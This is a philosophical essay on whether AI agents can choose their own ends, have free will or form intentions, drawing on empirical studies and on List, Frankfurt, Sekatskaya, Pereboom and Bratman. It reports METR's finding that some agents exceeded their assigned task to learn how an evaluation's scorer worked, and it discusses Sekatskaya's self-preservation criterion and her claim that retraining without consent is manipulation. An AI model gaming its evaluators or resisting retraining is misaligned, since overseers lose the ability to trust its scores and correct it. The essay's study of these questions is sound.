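Having a goal normally affects how someone works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' rankings of outcomes have this effect. They collected choices from seven models and fitted a ranking for each. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for checking. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund something high or low in that model's ranking, such as saving lives in a particular country. Other models judged the entries in pairs without knowing what was at stake.

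Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is no better than chance. The models could do better, since entries written with a prompt to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. The sponsor also had some effect. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no sponsor.

This is the strongest evidence against treating a model's ranking as a list of its ends. The models had consistent preferences and could work harder, but they didn't work harder for what they preferred. A more charitable explanation is that a model made helpful by training may be like a doctor who prefers one patient to another but treats both equally well because she thinks that is her job. Even then, the model's end in working would be to do the job well, and its ranking would play no part.

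Anthropic tests something closer to action, which of two tasks a model would rather do. It covers this under model welfare in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. *Task Preferences*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a comparison of 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs. For every model Anthropic tested, the best predictors of preference were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. The link with difficulty was strongest for Mythos Preview, which was also the first model with a clear preference for tasks that involved complexity and freedom to explore. The card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, also has sections on task preferences and trade-offs, according to *Opus 4.8 Part 2*.

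Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so we would expect them to prefer helpful and harmless tasks. The preference for difficult tasks is more interesting, but training might explain that too, if it rewarded success on long and difficult tasks. *Model Welfare*, from the same summary, adds that the preferences Mythos Preview expressed were correlated with internal signals that researchers associate with emotion concepts. That correlation makes it less likely that the answers are only words, but it doesn't show that the model would take up difficult tasks if nobody offered it any.

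### Effort and persistence with an assigned goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities for a goal in the prompt. They define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model could reach 17 cm by making full use of its measuring ability, but averages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by its possible gain, which is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it does as well as its limited abilities allow.

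The researchers estimated those abilities by giving the models each part of the task separately, such as finding the height of a single block. Most of the eight models scored below 1. They took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task, and most of them then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before going ahead. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed below its abilities.

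Everitt and colleagues tested these models in early 2025, and newer ones may well try harder. The measure remains useful because it separates trying from succeeding. But a low score could mean either that the model pursues its goal half-heartedly or that it is also pursuing another end, such as finishing quickly, which training could have instilled. The researchers acknowledge this and stress that they measured only goals they had set. A model that scores 0.75 on their tower-building task could score 1 on a project of its own, or it could have no such projects.

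They also tested persistence by having a tower collapse partway through, after which the model could either rebuild it or give up. The models that scored well on goal-directedness mostly rebuilt more. In another test, they counted how many measurements a model took before it stopped. They noticed that weaker models sometimes got stuck and kept repeating the same command, which looks like determination from the outside.

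*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent kept to its goal when the researchers rearranged its surroundings without making the task harder, so it showed plasticity in Nagel's sense. However, irrelevant cues that resembled goals distracted it.

Studies of long runs have also concentrated on assigned goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit for a simulated investment fund, while putting them under pressure from news and messages to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stuck to the profit goal almost perfectly.

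The researchers then let newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted toward reducing emissions. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. In another test, they changed the instructions from pursuing profit to reducing emissions halfway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but a version of the same Claude model that reasoned at length before acting usually switched.

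These results complicate the evidence from free weeks. The agents that kept working on Szeider's ant project and Gemini's email tool could consult their own past work. If a model will also continue another agent's mistakes, then continuing its own project may show only that it follows the record of earlier work. Many people have a similar weakness and finish a bad novel because they are already on page 300, but we would hesitate to say that finishing it was their purpose in any important sense.

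### Deployed systems

Agents in ordinary use sometimes choose their own tasks, but within ends that people have set. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts working when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. In one overnight session, it received no explicit task and selected, carried out and corrected its own work. It used built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, and its policy allowed only reports, new tools and maintenance that the user could undo. Like a night porter, it decided what to do that night within a role that people had defined in advance.

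OpenAI described a similar division of labour in *Research acceleration* in September 2026. It said that its "automated research intern" could carry out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, but that people still set OpenAI's research priorities. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that some of OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task during an evaluation, and that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

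Nobody had assigned that investigation to the agents. But an agent that understands how it will be scored can get a better score, so the investigation is easiest to explain as a means to that end. If the agents had kept investigating after they learned that the score no longer counted, that would be evidence of a different end.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An investigator could combine several of these tests on the library's agent. She saves the agent at the start of its free week and runs 100 copies from that point. She tells the copies that they may do nothing, and she doesn't describe their character. She then runs another 100 copies with each of several other wordings of the instructions.

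The first 100 runs show whether the agent's goal varies when conditions stay the same. The other runs show how much the wording matters. If about 70 copies in every batch test the conjecture, the agent has a stable leaning. Differences of up to about ten between batches of 100 could be due to chance. If the number falls from 70 to 15 when she replaces "explore" with "make use of the time", the choice depends mostly on the wording.

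Next, she swaps the notes of copies that chose different projects, so a copy that was testing the conjecture now finds notes saying it was tidying the records. If the copies continue each other's projects as readily as their own, their persistence comes from the notes and not from any leaning in the model.

The investigator can test whether the agent is following a habit by using devaluation, a method psychologists use with animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then feeds it until it no longer wants any. The rat now presses less if it was pressing to get food, but keeps pressing as before if that had become a habit. The investigator can similarly make the agent's project pointless while keeping its tools and instructions the same. For the copies that are tidying the records, she might add a note to the files saying that a tidy set already exists and will replace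 the messy one on Friday.

She can combine this with two other changes. She disables the tool that the agent is using, and in separate runs she repeats the test with the closing library. Three explanations of the agent's project then predict different patterns:

| Change | A habit | A means of serving the library | An end of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's usual tool stops working | Repeats the command or stops | Finds another way | Finds another way |
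| Someone else has already achieved the result | Carries on | Stops | Stops |
| The library needs nothing more | Carries on | Stops | Carries on |

The three rows together identify an end of the agent's own, though no single row is enough. Gemini's struggle with the email tool belongs in the first row. It rules out a simple habit, but Gemini could still have been serving someone else's end.

A researcher would still want to know how much of the agent's leaning came from human writing. She could train two small models on texts that differ only in what people mostly do with their free time, which is mathematics in one set and tidying up in the other. If each model's choices match its texts, the leaning is learned. But being learned wouldn't by itself make the leaning a mere habit. A girl who grows up among musicians may take up the violin because everyone around her plays, and a few years later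 she may change teachers, move to another city and give up her evenings to play it well.

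## Whether choosing ends amounts to will

Suppose the library's agent passes all these tests, and settling the conjecture turns out to be an end it chose for itself. Ackoff would say it displays will. Most philosophers who write about free will would want to know more, though they disagree about what. They might ask whether the agent's intentions control what it does, whether it endorses its own desires, or who gave it the leanings that guided its choice.

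### List's three conditions

List holds that an AI system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions, which he applies to people as well:

1. Intentional agency: the system can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action that it could take.
3. Causal control: its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

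He thinks judges already rely on these conditions. They hold a man responsible for a crime he planned but not for harm he caused while sleepwalking, and they don't ask whether he could have broken the laws of nature or controlled everything that shaped his character.

Control needs explaining because a person's intentions and her brain cells both seem to cause what she does. List calls an intention the difference-making cause of an action if the person wouldn't act without it and would act with it in other similar circumstances.

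His example is raising an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He wouldn't raise it if he didn't intend to vote "yes", and with that intention he would raise it even if someone had moved the chairs. The exact state of his brain doesn't make the difference in this way, because he would still have voted "yes" if one nerve cell had fired a moment later.

In the free week, the agent could take up several projects. List would look for these alternatives at the level where we describe it as an agent, whatever its circuits are doing. Whether it has beliefs and desires is a separate dispute, so we can assume for now that it does. An investigator can then test whether the agent's decisions control its actions. She removes the decision to test the conjecture from one copy's record and sees whether that copy stops checking primes. She also gives the decision to copies with renamed folders or slower computers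 and sees whether they all start checking primes.

Even if both counterfactuals hold, they show only that the agent's intention controls its calculations. Ackoff's claim was about selecting ends, so we also need to know what controls the intention. At a sampling temperature of 1, the agent chooses tidying on about a quarter of runs despite leaning toward the conjecture, so that leaning doesn't fully control the choice. The agent could therefore have rather poor control over what it decided on Monday even if it has excellent control over everything it does on Tuesday.

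Unlike Dennett, List thinks that successfully explaining a system by its beliefs and desires is only evidence of what the system can do, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. So on List's view, we could be wrong about whether a machine has free will even if our explanations of it worked well.

He denies free will to the chess computer because a simple rule covers its moves. But he notes a possible reply, that we may still be describing a choice if we can state the rule only by saying that the computer makes the move with the highest value. The library's agent differs because nobody could write out a usable rule for it. Complexity isn't enough to pass List's test, though, because describing a system as choosing must also help explain what it does. A hurricane is far too complex to follow molecule by molecule, but supposing that it wants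 to reach Florida doesn't help explain its path.

List is offering a test here. He says explicitly that he isn't trying to settle whether any current AI system passes it.

### Systems that wait for a prompt

A driverless taxi does nothing until someone gives it a destination, and a chatbot does nothing until someone writes to it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we therefore shouldn't regard such machines as acting on their own. He thinks we should see their agency as part of a collaboration in which humans initiate, supervise and manage what the machines do.

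List replies that he claims free will for a system only while it is making choices. Between prompts it may be on standby, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines machines with longer active periods, such as a military drone that watches a coastline for months and has to deal with threats nobody defined beforehand. He thinks the capacity to take initiative is a matter of degree.

The comparison with hibernation answers only part of the objection, by explaining why a system can be an agent even though something has to wake it up. A man whose alarm clock wakes him can still decide what to do with the day. But Nyholm also mentions supervision and management, and nobody supervises or manages a hibernating bear. The coastline drone example doesn't answer this part of the objection either, since the drone may choose how to respond to a strange boat but an officer has told it to guard the coast.

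The free week is a better reply to Nyholm than either of List's examples, because the agent has no instructions left and no one is managing it. The program that runs the loop still calls the model after every step, but those calls are more like the alarm clock than the officer, because they don't tell the model which project to pursue.

### Consciousness and blame

List considers consciousness neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but feels nothing, could meet all three of his conditions for free will. A being that had experiences but never chose or controlled anything would be conscious without free will. He adds that people and many animals may have both.

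List's answer depends on his first condition, intentional agency. Some philosophers think that only conscious beings can have intentions, and if they are right, the zombie has no intentional agency and fails List's test. List knows this, and says he prefers "thin" definitions that don't build in such assumptions. That is a sensible way to organise a theory, but it won't persuade anyone who holds the demanding reading because they think consciousness is necessary.

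List also separates free will from moral responsibility. To deserve blame, an agent must be capable of moral thought as well as choice. Great apes probably have free will in his sense but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. So the agent might freely choose to test the conjecture and leave the records in a mess, yet not deserve blame for neglecting the librarians.

### Martela's two machines

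The Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela claims that some current systems meet List's three conditions for free will. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* includes the abstract of his 2025 paper and his comments on it. The paper's two examples are *Voyager*, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone that he describes as having the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft.

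Martela argues that the only viable way to explain either machine's behaviour is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He infers that both have "functional free will", which a system has if understanding and predicting its behaviour requires observers to assume that it makes free choices. He thinks this applies broadly to agents built on language models. He doesn't infer that they are conscious or that they have "physical free will", in which intentions would alter chains of physical causes.

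List broadly agrees with Martela's approach but rejects the distinction between functional and physical free will, because it may suggest that the functional kind is second-rate. List argues that there is only one kind of free will, and that it is a property of agents rather than of physics.

Even if Martela is right about *Voyager*, it provides little evidence about choosing ends, because its overall goal came from the prompt. We may well need to mention goals to explain why it chose cactus instead of sand, but it was only choosing a means. Spitenik can't provide that evidence either, because Martela made it up, though it illustrates what we might have to say about such a drone if one existed.

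In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he says we can blame an AI drone, but its developer still carries the main responsibility. He compares the drone to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to teach it not to bite, but the owner should have trained it or kept it away from children.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

A person can want something and wish that she didn't. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, built an account of the will on this fact. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, summarises the main terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is whichever desire produces her action. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition.

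Having a second-order desire isn't enough for a second-order volition. To understand her patients, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug. But she has no wish to take it, and she doesn't want the craving to make her take it.

Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, but he "does not care about his will" (quoted in *Frankfurt's Theory*, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi). An unwilling addict does care. He wants to be moved by his desire to stay clean, but he acts on his craving instead. In Frankfurt's view neither has a free will, because the addict's will isn't the one he wants and the wanton has no preference about what his will is.

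Frankfurt's account explains what went wrong when the man who had decided to give up smoking still smoked on 30 days out of 100. On those days his craving moved him, though he wanted his resolution to. It also follows that a system could be purposeful in Ackoff's sense and still be a wanton, since it might switch between ends without caring which desire had moved it.

It is harder to say what a second-order volition would be in a machine. Suppose the library's agent notices in its log that it keeps polishing its programs instead of running them, so it writes itself a rule against this and follows it. That looks like self-control, but the agent might have written the rule only to settle the conjecture sooner. A chess program that stopped spending time on hopeless positions would be doing something similar.

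An investigator could offer the agent two versions of its future instructions. Under both, it would go on testing the conjecture, equally fast and equally well. Under one it would do so because the question interests it, and under the other because it expects praise. If all it wants is to settle the conjecture, it should be indifferent. If it gives up an hour of its computing time to get the first version, and does so in most runs, that would be some evidence that it cares what moves it. (Simply asking the agent would show less, since there are a great many stories in which people would rather be curious than vain.)

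Frankfurt's account can also seem to push the problem up a level. If a first-order desire may fail to represent what the smoker really wants, so may a second-order one. He might have picked up his disapproval of smoking from a nagging brother and never thought about it. Adding third-order desires wouldn't help, because we could ask the same question about them. Frankfurt later emphasised wholehearted identification, in which a person is no longer divided about which desire should move her. But being wholehearted doesn't show that she formed her view herself.

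### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza judge a person's control by how their decisions respond to reasons. They take the mechanism that actually produced an action, such as ordinary deliberation, and ask what action it would have produced if there had been a good reason to do something else.

Fischer and Ravizza's account doesn't require List's second condition. Suppose the library had installed a hidden program that would have replaced any other choice with the conjecture. The agent chose the conjecture anyway, so the program did nothing. The agent couldn't have ended up with a different project, but its own comparison of the projects produced the result. On their account, the agent can have control in such a case as long as that comparison was sensitive to reasons.

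Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, adopts Fischer and Ravizza's notion of weak reasons-responsiveness. A mechanism has this property if there is at least one possible situation in which it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on that reason. A gambler who would leave the casino if it caught fire, but not to save his house or his marriage, meets this low standard. For moral responsibility, Fischer and Ravizza also required the reasons that a mechanism recognises to form an intelligible pattern.

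Sekatskaya thinks current language models already show some responsiveness to reasons. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims conflict. When a friend asks for an opinion on their mediocre novel, nobody can be both perfectly honest and perfectly kind, and there is no exact procedure for balancing the two. A model has to work out what the person wants and find a compromise. She asks why a system that can respond to somebody else's reasons couldn't respond to its own.

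Perhaps it could, but the example doesn't show that it has any. A good butler can tell that his employer would like the window open, but we learn very little from this about what the butler would like. The library's agent is a better test during its free week. It meets the weak standard if it would give up the conjecture after finding a proof among the letters. To meet the stronger one, it would also have to put the work aside for other good reasons, such as learning that its calculations were slowing down the library's catalogue, and ignore bad ones, such as a change in the colour of its folder icons.

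### Five criteria for a digital agent

Responsiveness to reasons is one of five criteria that Sekatskaya proposes for genuine digital agency. They fit the library's agent unevenly:

| Criterion | What it requires | The library's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Keeping track of its own continued operation and protecting it | Its log shows no sign of this |
| Autonomous action initiation | Starting its own activity | Partly met: it picks the project, but an ordinary program keeps calling the model |
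| Psychological continuity | Carrying beliefs, intentions and dispositions forward in time | Met for as long as its record lasts |
| Weak reasons-responsiveness | Being able to recognise and act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise | Met if a proof among the letters would stop it |
| Stable personality frame | Keeping its core values and ways of reasoning as it develops | The network keeps these stable, but the agent can't develop them |

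She treats agency as a matter of degree and puts current language models somewhere in the middle. She points out that animals developed the capacity to start acting long before the capacity to reason, because they had to find food and avoid predators first. Language models developed in the opposite order, so they can analyse a problem in depth and still do nothing about it unless someone asks.

Self-preservation seems out of place as a criterion for will. Sekatskaya argues that a system with long-term goals must protect its own operation to achieve them. That is often true, but a pilot who stays at the controls of a burning plane so that her passengers can jump does not lack will. An agent also has no need to survive after its project is finished.

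Her account of the personality frame is more useful. The frame consists of an agent's basic ways of reasoning, stable preferences and higher-order goals. An agent develops its character freely, she says, if the changes come from within and fit this frame. It is manipulated if somebody else overwrites its values without its consent. By this standard the library's agent has very little freedom to develop, since it can revise its notes but not the network that interprets them.

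Sekatskaya uses a thought experiment to connect the frame to Frankfurt's idea of identification. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people from caring about babies. People who do care would refuse to take it, even for a reward. She thinks a very advanced machine that could delete its concern for humans might also refuse to do so, provided it identified with that concern wholeheartedly.

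But a refusal wouldn't show that it did. Bostrom's paper-clip machine would refuse a pill that made it prefer staples, because taking it would lead to fewer paper clips. The machine needn't have any view about what sort of machine to be. Likewise, a person might refuse the Psychopathy Pill purely to keep babies safe, and wanting babies to be safe is a first-order desire. To find out whether she also wants to be a person who cares, we would have to offer her a pill that removed her feeling for babies but left her behaviour toward them unchanged.

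### The objection from origin

The agent's history, which has hardly mattered so far, matters a great deal to Rehak (2025) in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*. Rehak writes that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. He says ChatGPT's answers vary because developers decided to build in random parameters. When a system doesn't do what it is for, the manufacturer adjusts it, which he takes as a further sign that it is a tool.

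Applied to the free week, the objection runs:

1. A designer fixed the leanings that led the agent to its end.
2. If someone else fixed the leanings that lead an agent to an end, its choice of that end isn't its own.
3. So the agent's choice isn't its own.

The first premise fits a program with a list of goals well. It fits trained systems less well, since training can produce goals that nobody intended, as it did in CoinRun. The engineers who built the library's agent chose its training text and rewards, but they may not have wanted, or even foreseen, its preference for prime numbers over filing. We could weaken the premise to say that *something* outside the agent fixed its leanings. That premise would be nearly certain, but the second premise would then have to cover parents, schools and genes as well as designers.

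Philosophers have defended something like the second premise in a long debate about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* sets out the general form of a manipulation argument against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. The argument's first premise is that a person whom others manipulate into doing something isn't free or responsible, even if she meets every condition that compatibilists have proposed. Its other premise is that a person in a deterministic world doesn't differ from her in any relevant way. The conclusion is that nobody in a deterministic world is free or responsible.

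Derk Pereboom's version has four cases. In each, a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. He acts in character and in line with his second-order desires, and he would have held back if the reasons against killing her had been strong enough.

- In Case 1, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment with a device like a radio transmitter, and they make him reason selfishly.
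- In Case 2, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and have left him alone since.
- In Case 3, his family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- In Case 4, nobody manipulated him, but he lives in a deterministic world, and its past and its laws led to the same selfish reasoning.

Pereboom thinks Plum clearly isn't responsible in Case 1. He finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation for why Plum isn't responsible in any of the cases is that causes beyond Plum's control produced his decision.

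For machines, Case 1 resembles engineers adjusting the network while it is running to increase its interest in primes. Training is closer to Case 2.

Alfred Mele's case leaves out programming and radio transmitters altogether. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen thirty years from now. She lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and its present state, so she can work out exactly which fertilised egg, or zygote, will grow into a person who brings the event about. She puts the atoms together and places the zygote in a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, who has excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, judges that a certain action is best, and does it, just as Diana planned. The argument then has two premises:

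1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't responsible for what he does.
2. In this respect, his zygote doesn't differ significantly from any ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.

The argument Mele presents, but does not endorse, concludes that determinism rules out free action. Ernie is in some ways a better model of a trained machine than Plum, because Diana never interferes with him after creating him, just as engineers might release a model and never change it. But she knows exactly what he will do, whereas the engineers probably couldn't have predicted which project the library's agent would choose.

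### Hard-line and soft-line replies

Compatibilists have two main ways to answer. Those who take the hard line accept that a manipulated person can be free. *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* gives the example of Ruppert, who is causally determined to steal a car. He has reasons for stealing it and wants to be the kind of person who steals it. He would respond to reasons against stealing it, and he can take moral considerations into account. Compatibilists hold that this is enough for him to act freely. A hard-liner can then go through Pereboom's cases in reverse. If Plum is responsible in Case 4, and neighbouring cases don't differ in any way that matters, he is also responsible in Case 1.

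That is consistent, but Case 1 is hard to accept. Soft-liners look for a difference between the cases. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, describes them as holding that the agent is responsible in some manipulation cases and not in others, because some of the cases leave a plausible compatibilist condition unmet. Demetriou prefers this approach in *The Soft-line Solution*, arguing that the four cases are open to more than one interpretation and that the hard-line reply fails to deal with many of them.

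Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, rejects the second premise of Mele's argument based on a closer look at what Diana does. Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, argues that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. In her view, the premises show at most that free action and deterministic laws never occur together. Showing that the laws *prevent* free action would take a further argument about the best explanation.

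Her point also applies to machines. Even if no designed system has ever chosen an end of its own, it doesn't follow that having a designer prevented it. Those systems might also all have lacked feelings, bodies, or any way to revise their values, and the absence of any one of these could be the reason.

Pereboom's conclusion is also about deserving blame, and an end can be someone's own even if he doesn't deserve blame for pursuing it. In Case 2, Plum wants White dead and would go on wanting it even if all the neuroscientists died. Anyone trying to protect her should assume that killing her is his purpose. In Case 1, it is more natural to say that the purpose belongs to the neuroscientists, because it would vanish as soon as they pressed a different button. If that is right, the cases differ in whose end it is, whatever we decide about blame.

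### Design, upbringing and evolution

The simplest reply to the objection from origin is that human ends have outside causes too. Nobody chose their genes, their parents or the language they learned to think in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that, if determinism is true, we aren't the ultimate causal sources of our actions, because their causes lie in the distant past. Someone who accepts this may conclude that neither people nor machines choose their ends, but can't use it to distinguish people from machines. Most philosophers don't go that far. In a survey that List cites, almost 60% called themselves compatibilists.

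Defenders of the objection therefore need to explain why design is worse than upbringing or evolution. The most obvious difference is that a designer has intentions and evolution has none. But two copies of the library's agent could be identical in every detail, except that engineers trained one and the other arose by chance in a computer's memory. Both would choose the same project for the same reasons. It would be strange if only the accidental copy's choice were its own.

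Still, some purposes do depend on a thing's history. A stone that a river wore into the shape of an axe isn't an axe, though someone could use it as one. A designer's intention can give a thing a derived purpose, but the thing can also have an original purpose. A king may have a son in order to have an heir, while the son may care only about hawking. Founders also design companies, and List thinks companies can arguably meet his three conditions. A company that began by mining coal may end up selling insurance.

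Precision is a more promising difference. Parents can encourage a child to love music, but they can't set exactly how strong that love will be. Diana could, which is partly why she is disturbing. Engineers are somewhere in between, because they can set a reward exactly but may be surprised by the goals that result, as they were with CoinRun. To that extent, machines whose goals surprise their engineers are less like Ernie.

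Engineers also keep their power over a machine after making it. They can retrain the library's agent next week if they dislike what it did with its free time, whereas parents lose most of their influence as their children grow up. Sekatskaya considers such retraining manipulation if the agent doesn't consent to it. It is unclear whether her view makes the original training manipulation too, since that also put values into the system from outside. She could answer that no agent existed yet whose values the training could override. Likewise, Diana didn't change Ernie's mind, because he didn't exist before she created him.

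This distinction between making an agent and altering one seems right, but the power to alter it still matters. If the engineers are watching and will correct any project they dislike, the agent has its end partly because they allow it, even if they never step in.

Upbringing probably differs most clearly from present-day training in what the learner can do afterwards. A woman who grew up in a strict religious community may start to doubt its teachings at thirty, and criticise her upbringing using the habits of reading and argument it gave her. Whether she leaves or stays, she has had some chance to examine the values she began with. The library's agent can write a critique of its own values on Monday, but the same network will read the critique on Tuesday and decide what to do about it. This limits what the agent can do now. An agent that had come about by accident would be just as limited,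 and a designer could remove the limit.

Suppose a mathematician wants the conjecture tested. She trains a model to find prime numbers more absorbing than anything else, lends it to the library, and makes sure the right letter is in the collection. The agent reads the letter and spends its free week on the conjecture, as she planned. On Wednesday she loses interest and tells it she no longer needs the result. If it stops, it was working for her. If it carries on, and would also drop the conjecture for a good enough reason of a kind she never thought of, then her purpose explains how it came to care about primes, but the purpose that keeps it working is no longer hers.

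## Whether artificial systems have intentions

An agent that keeps testing the conjecture after the mathematician has lost interest seems to intend to settle it. Whether it does depends on what an intention is. People use "want", "goal" and "intend" loosely, but the three are different. A man can want a cigarette and intend not to smoke one. He can want to be in Lisbon and in London on the same afternoon, but he can't sensibly intend both once he knows he can't do both. A torpedo has a goal in the 1943 sense, though few people would say that it intends anything.

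### Acting for a reason

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that we speak of intention in three ways. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, illustrates them using its own writing as the example. A student may intend to finish the thesis by the end of the year, type its words with the intention of finishing it, and work on it intentionally.

According to Anscombe, an action is intentional if we can ask "Why?" about it in a sense that calls for the agent's reasons. A man who kicks out his leg gives a reason if he says he was shaking off the snow, but only a cause if he says the doctor had tapped his knee. A language model can nearly always produce an answer that sounds like a reason, so this test is less useful for machines than for people.

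Another of Anscombe's examples is more helpful. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists could be identical. But if the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the detective's mistake is in his list. An intention is like the shopper's list, and a prediction is like the detective's.

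Engineers train language models to predict text, so an entry in the library agent's log such as "I will test the conjecture" could express an intention or only a prediction. An investigator could find out which by creating a mismatch between the log and the agent's conduct. She might alter the agent's files so that it seems to have spent Tuesday tidying the records. If the agent goes back to the primes, it is changing its conduct to fit the entry, as the shopper does with his list. If it changes the entry to "I will tidy the records", it is correcting the entry to fit its apparent conduct, as the detective does with his.

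The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that a person's main reason for an action is a favourable attitude, such as a desire, paired with a belief. In his view, the pair both makes sense of the action and causes it (summarised in Fourie, 2026, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*). The causal part matters because people can have reasons that they don't act on. For example, a woman may visit her rich aunt only out of love, even though she also hopes to inherit from her.

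Frankish (2024) uses the same idea in *What are large language models doing* to ask whether a chatbot really converses. When people ask a question, they usually want to know something and believe that the other person may be able to tell them. A chatbot that asks "What is your budget?" is conversing in this sense only if it asks because it wants to know the budget and believes the user may be able to tell it.

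Even then, the desire and the belief have to cause the action in the right way. In an old example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes him so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His desire to kill his uncle caused the death, but he didn't kill him intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about how to describe the right way for a desire and a belief to cause an action.

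### Plans as commitments

The American philosopher Michael Bratman thought that explaining action only by desires and beliefs leaves out what is special about intentions for the future. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) summarises his theory as the view that intentions constrain later deliberation, help people coordinate, and keep behaviour organised beyond the present moment.

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque called intention "choice with commitment". A woman who has decided to go to Edinburgh on Friday can turn down a dinner in London that evening without reconsidering the trip. If she merely wanted to go, she would weigh that wish against the dinner. Her decision also gives her problems to solve, such as how to get there and where to sleep. She can still change her mind, for example if the trains stop running, but she doesn't reconsider every hour.

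A system can select an end without this kind of commitment. Suppose a version of the library's agent compares all its possible projects again before every step. It scores the conjecture at 2 and tidying at 1.9, so it works on the conjecture on Monday and Tuesday. On Wednesday it finds another box of messy records, the score for tidying rises to 2.1, and it drops the conjecture at once. An agent with an intention in Bratman's sense would have treated the matter as settled, so it would have ignored such a small change and might not even have calculated the new score.

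Bratman also argued that someone can try to achieve an end without intending to achieve it. In his example, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are connected so that he can't hit both targets. Shooting at both is still sensible, because it improves his chance of hitting one. But he can't rationally intend to hit both, since he knows that's impossible, and he has no more reason to intend to hit one than the other. Bratman concluded that the man intends to hit neither target, although he is trying to hit each.

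The library's agent could be in the same position if it ran one program to look for a proof of the conjecture and another to look for a counterexample. It would be trying to find each, knowing that it couldn't find both. On Bratman's view, it could intend only to settle the question one way or the other.

### A test for what an action is for

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, formally define the intention with which an agent acts. They set aside intentions for the future, which were Bratman's main concern. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent, had the outcome been guaranteed under that action. Suppose Alice waters her plants, but would be just as happy to stay indoors if they were certain to grow anyway. By this definition, she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

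The definition separates intended outcomes from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were certain to burn anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

In symbols, for an action *a* and an alternative *b*, the agent intended the outcome if

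utility of *a* ≤ utility of *b* with the outcome guaranteed

For example, the library's agent might value settling the conjecture at 9 and having tidy records at 3. It tests the conjecture, because 9 is more than 3. If someone guaranteed that the conjecture would be settled either way, tidying the records would be worth 12. That is at least as much as testing is worth, so the agent intended to settle the conjecture.

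Agents often have more than one reason for an action. Suppose the agent values settling the conjecture at 5, pleasing the chief librarian at 4, and tidying still at 3. Testing the conjecture achieves the first two, for a total of 9. It also warms the server room, which is worth nothing to the agent.

| Guaranteed if the agent tidies instead | Utility of tidying | As good as testing (9)? |
|---|---|---|
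| Nothing | 3 | No |
| The server room gets warm | 3 | No |
| The librarian is pleased | 7 | No |
| The conjecture is settled | 8 | No |
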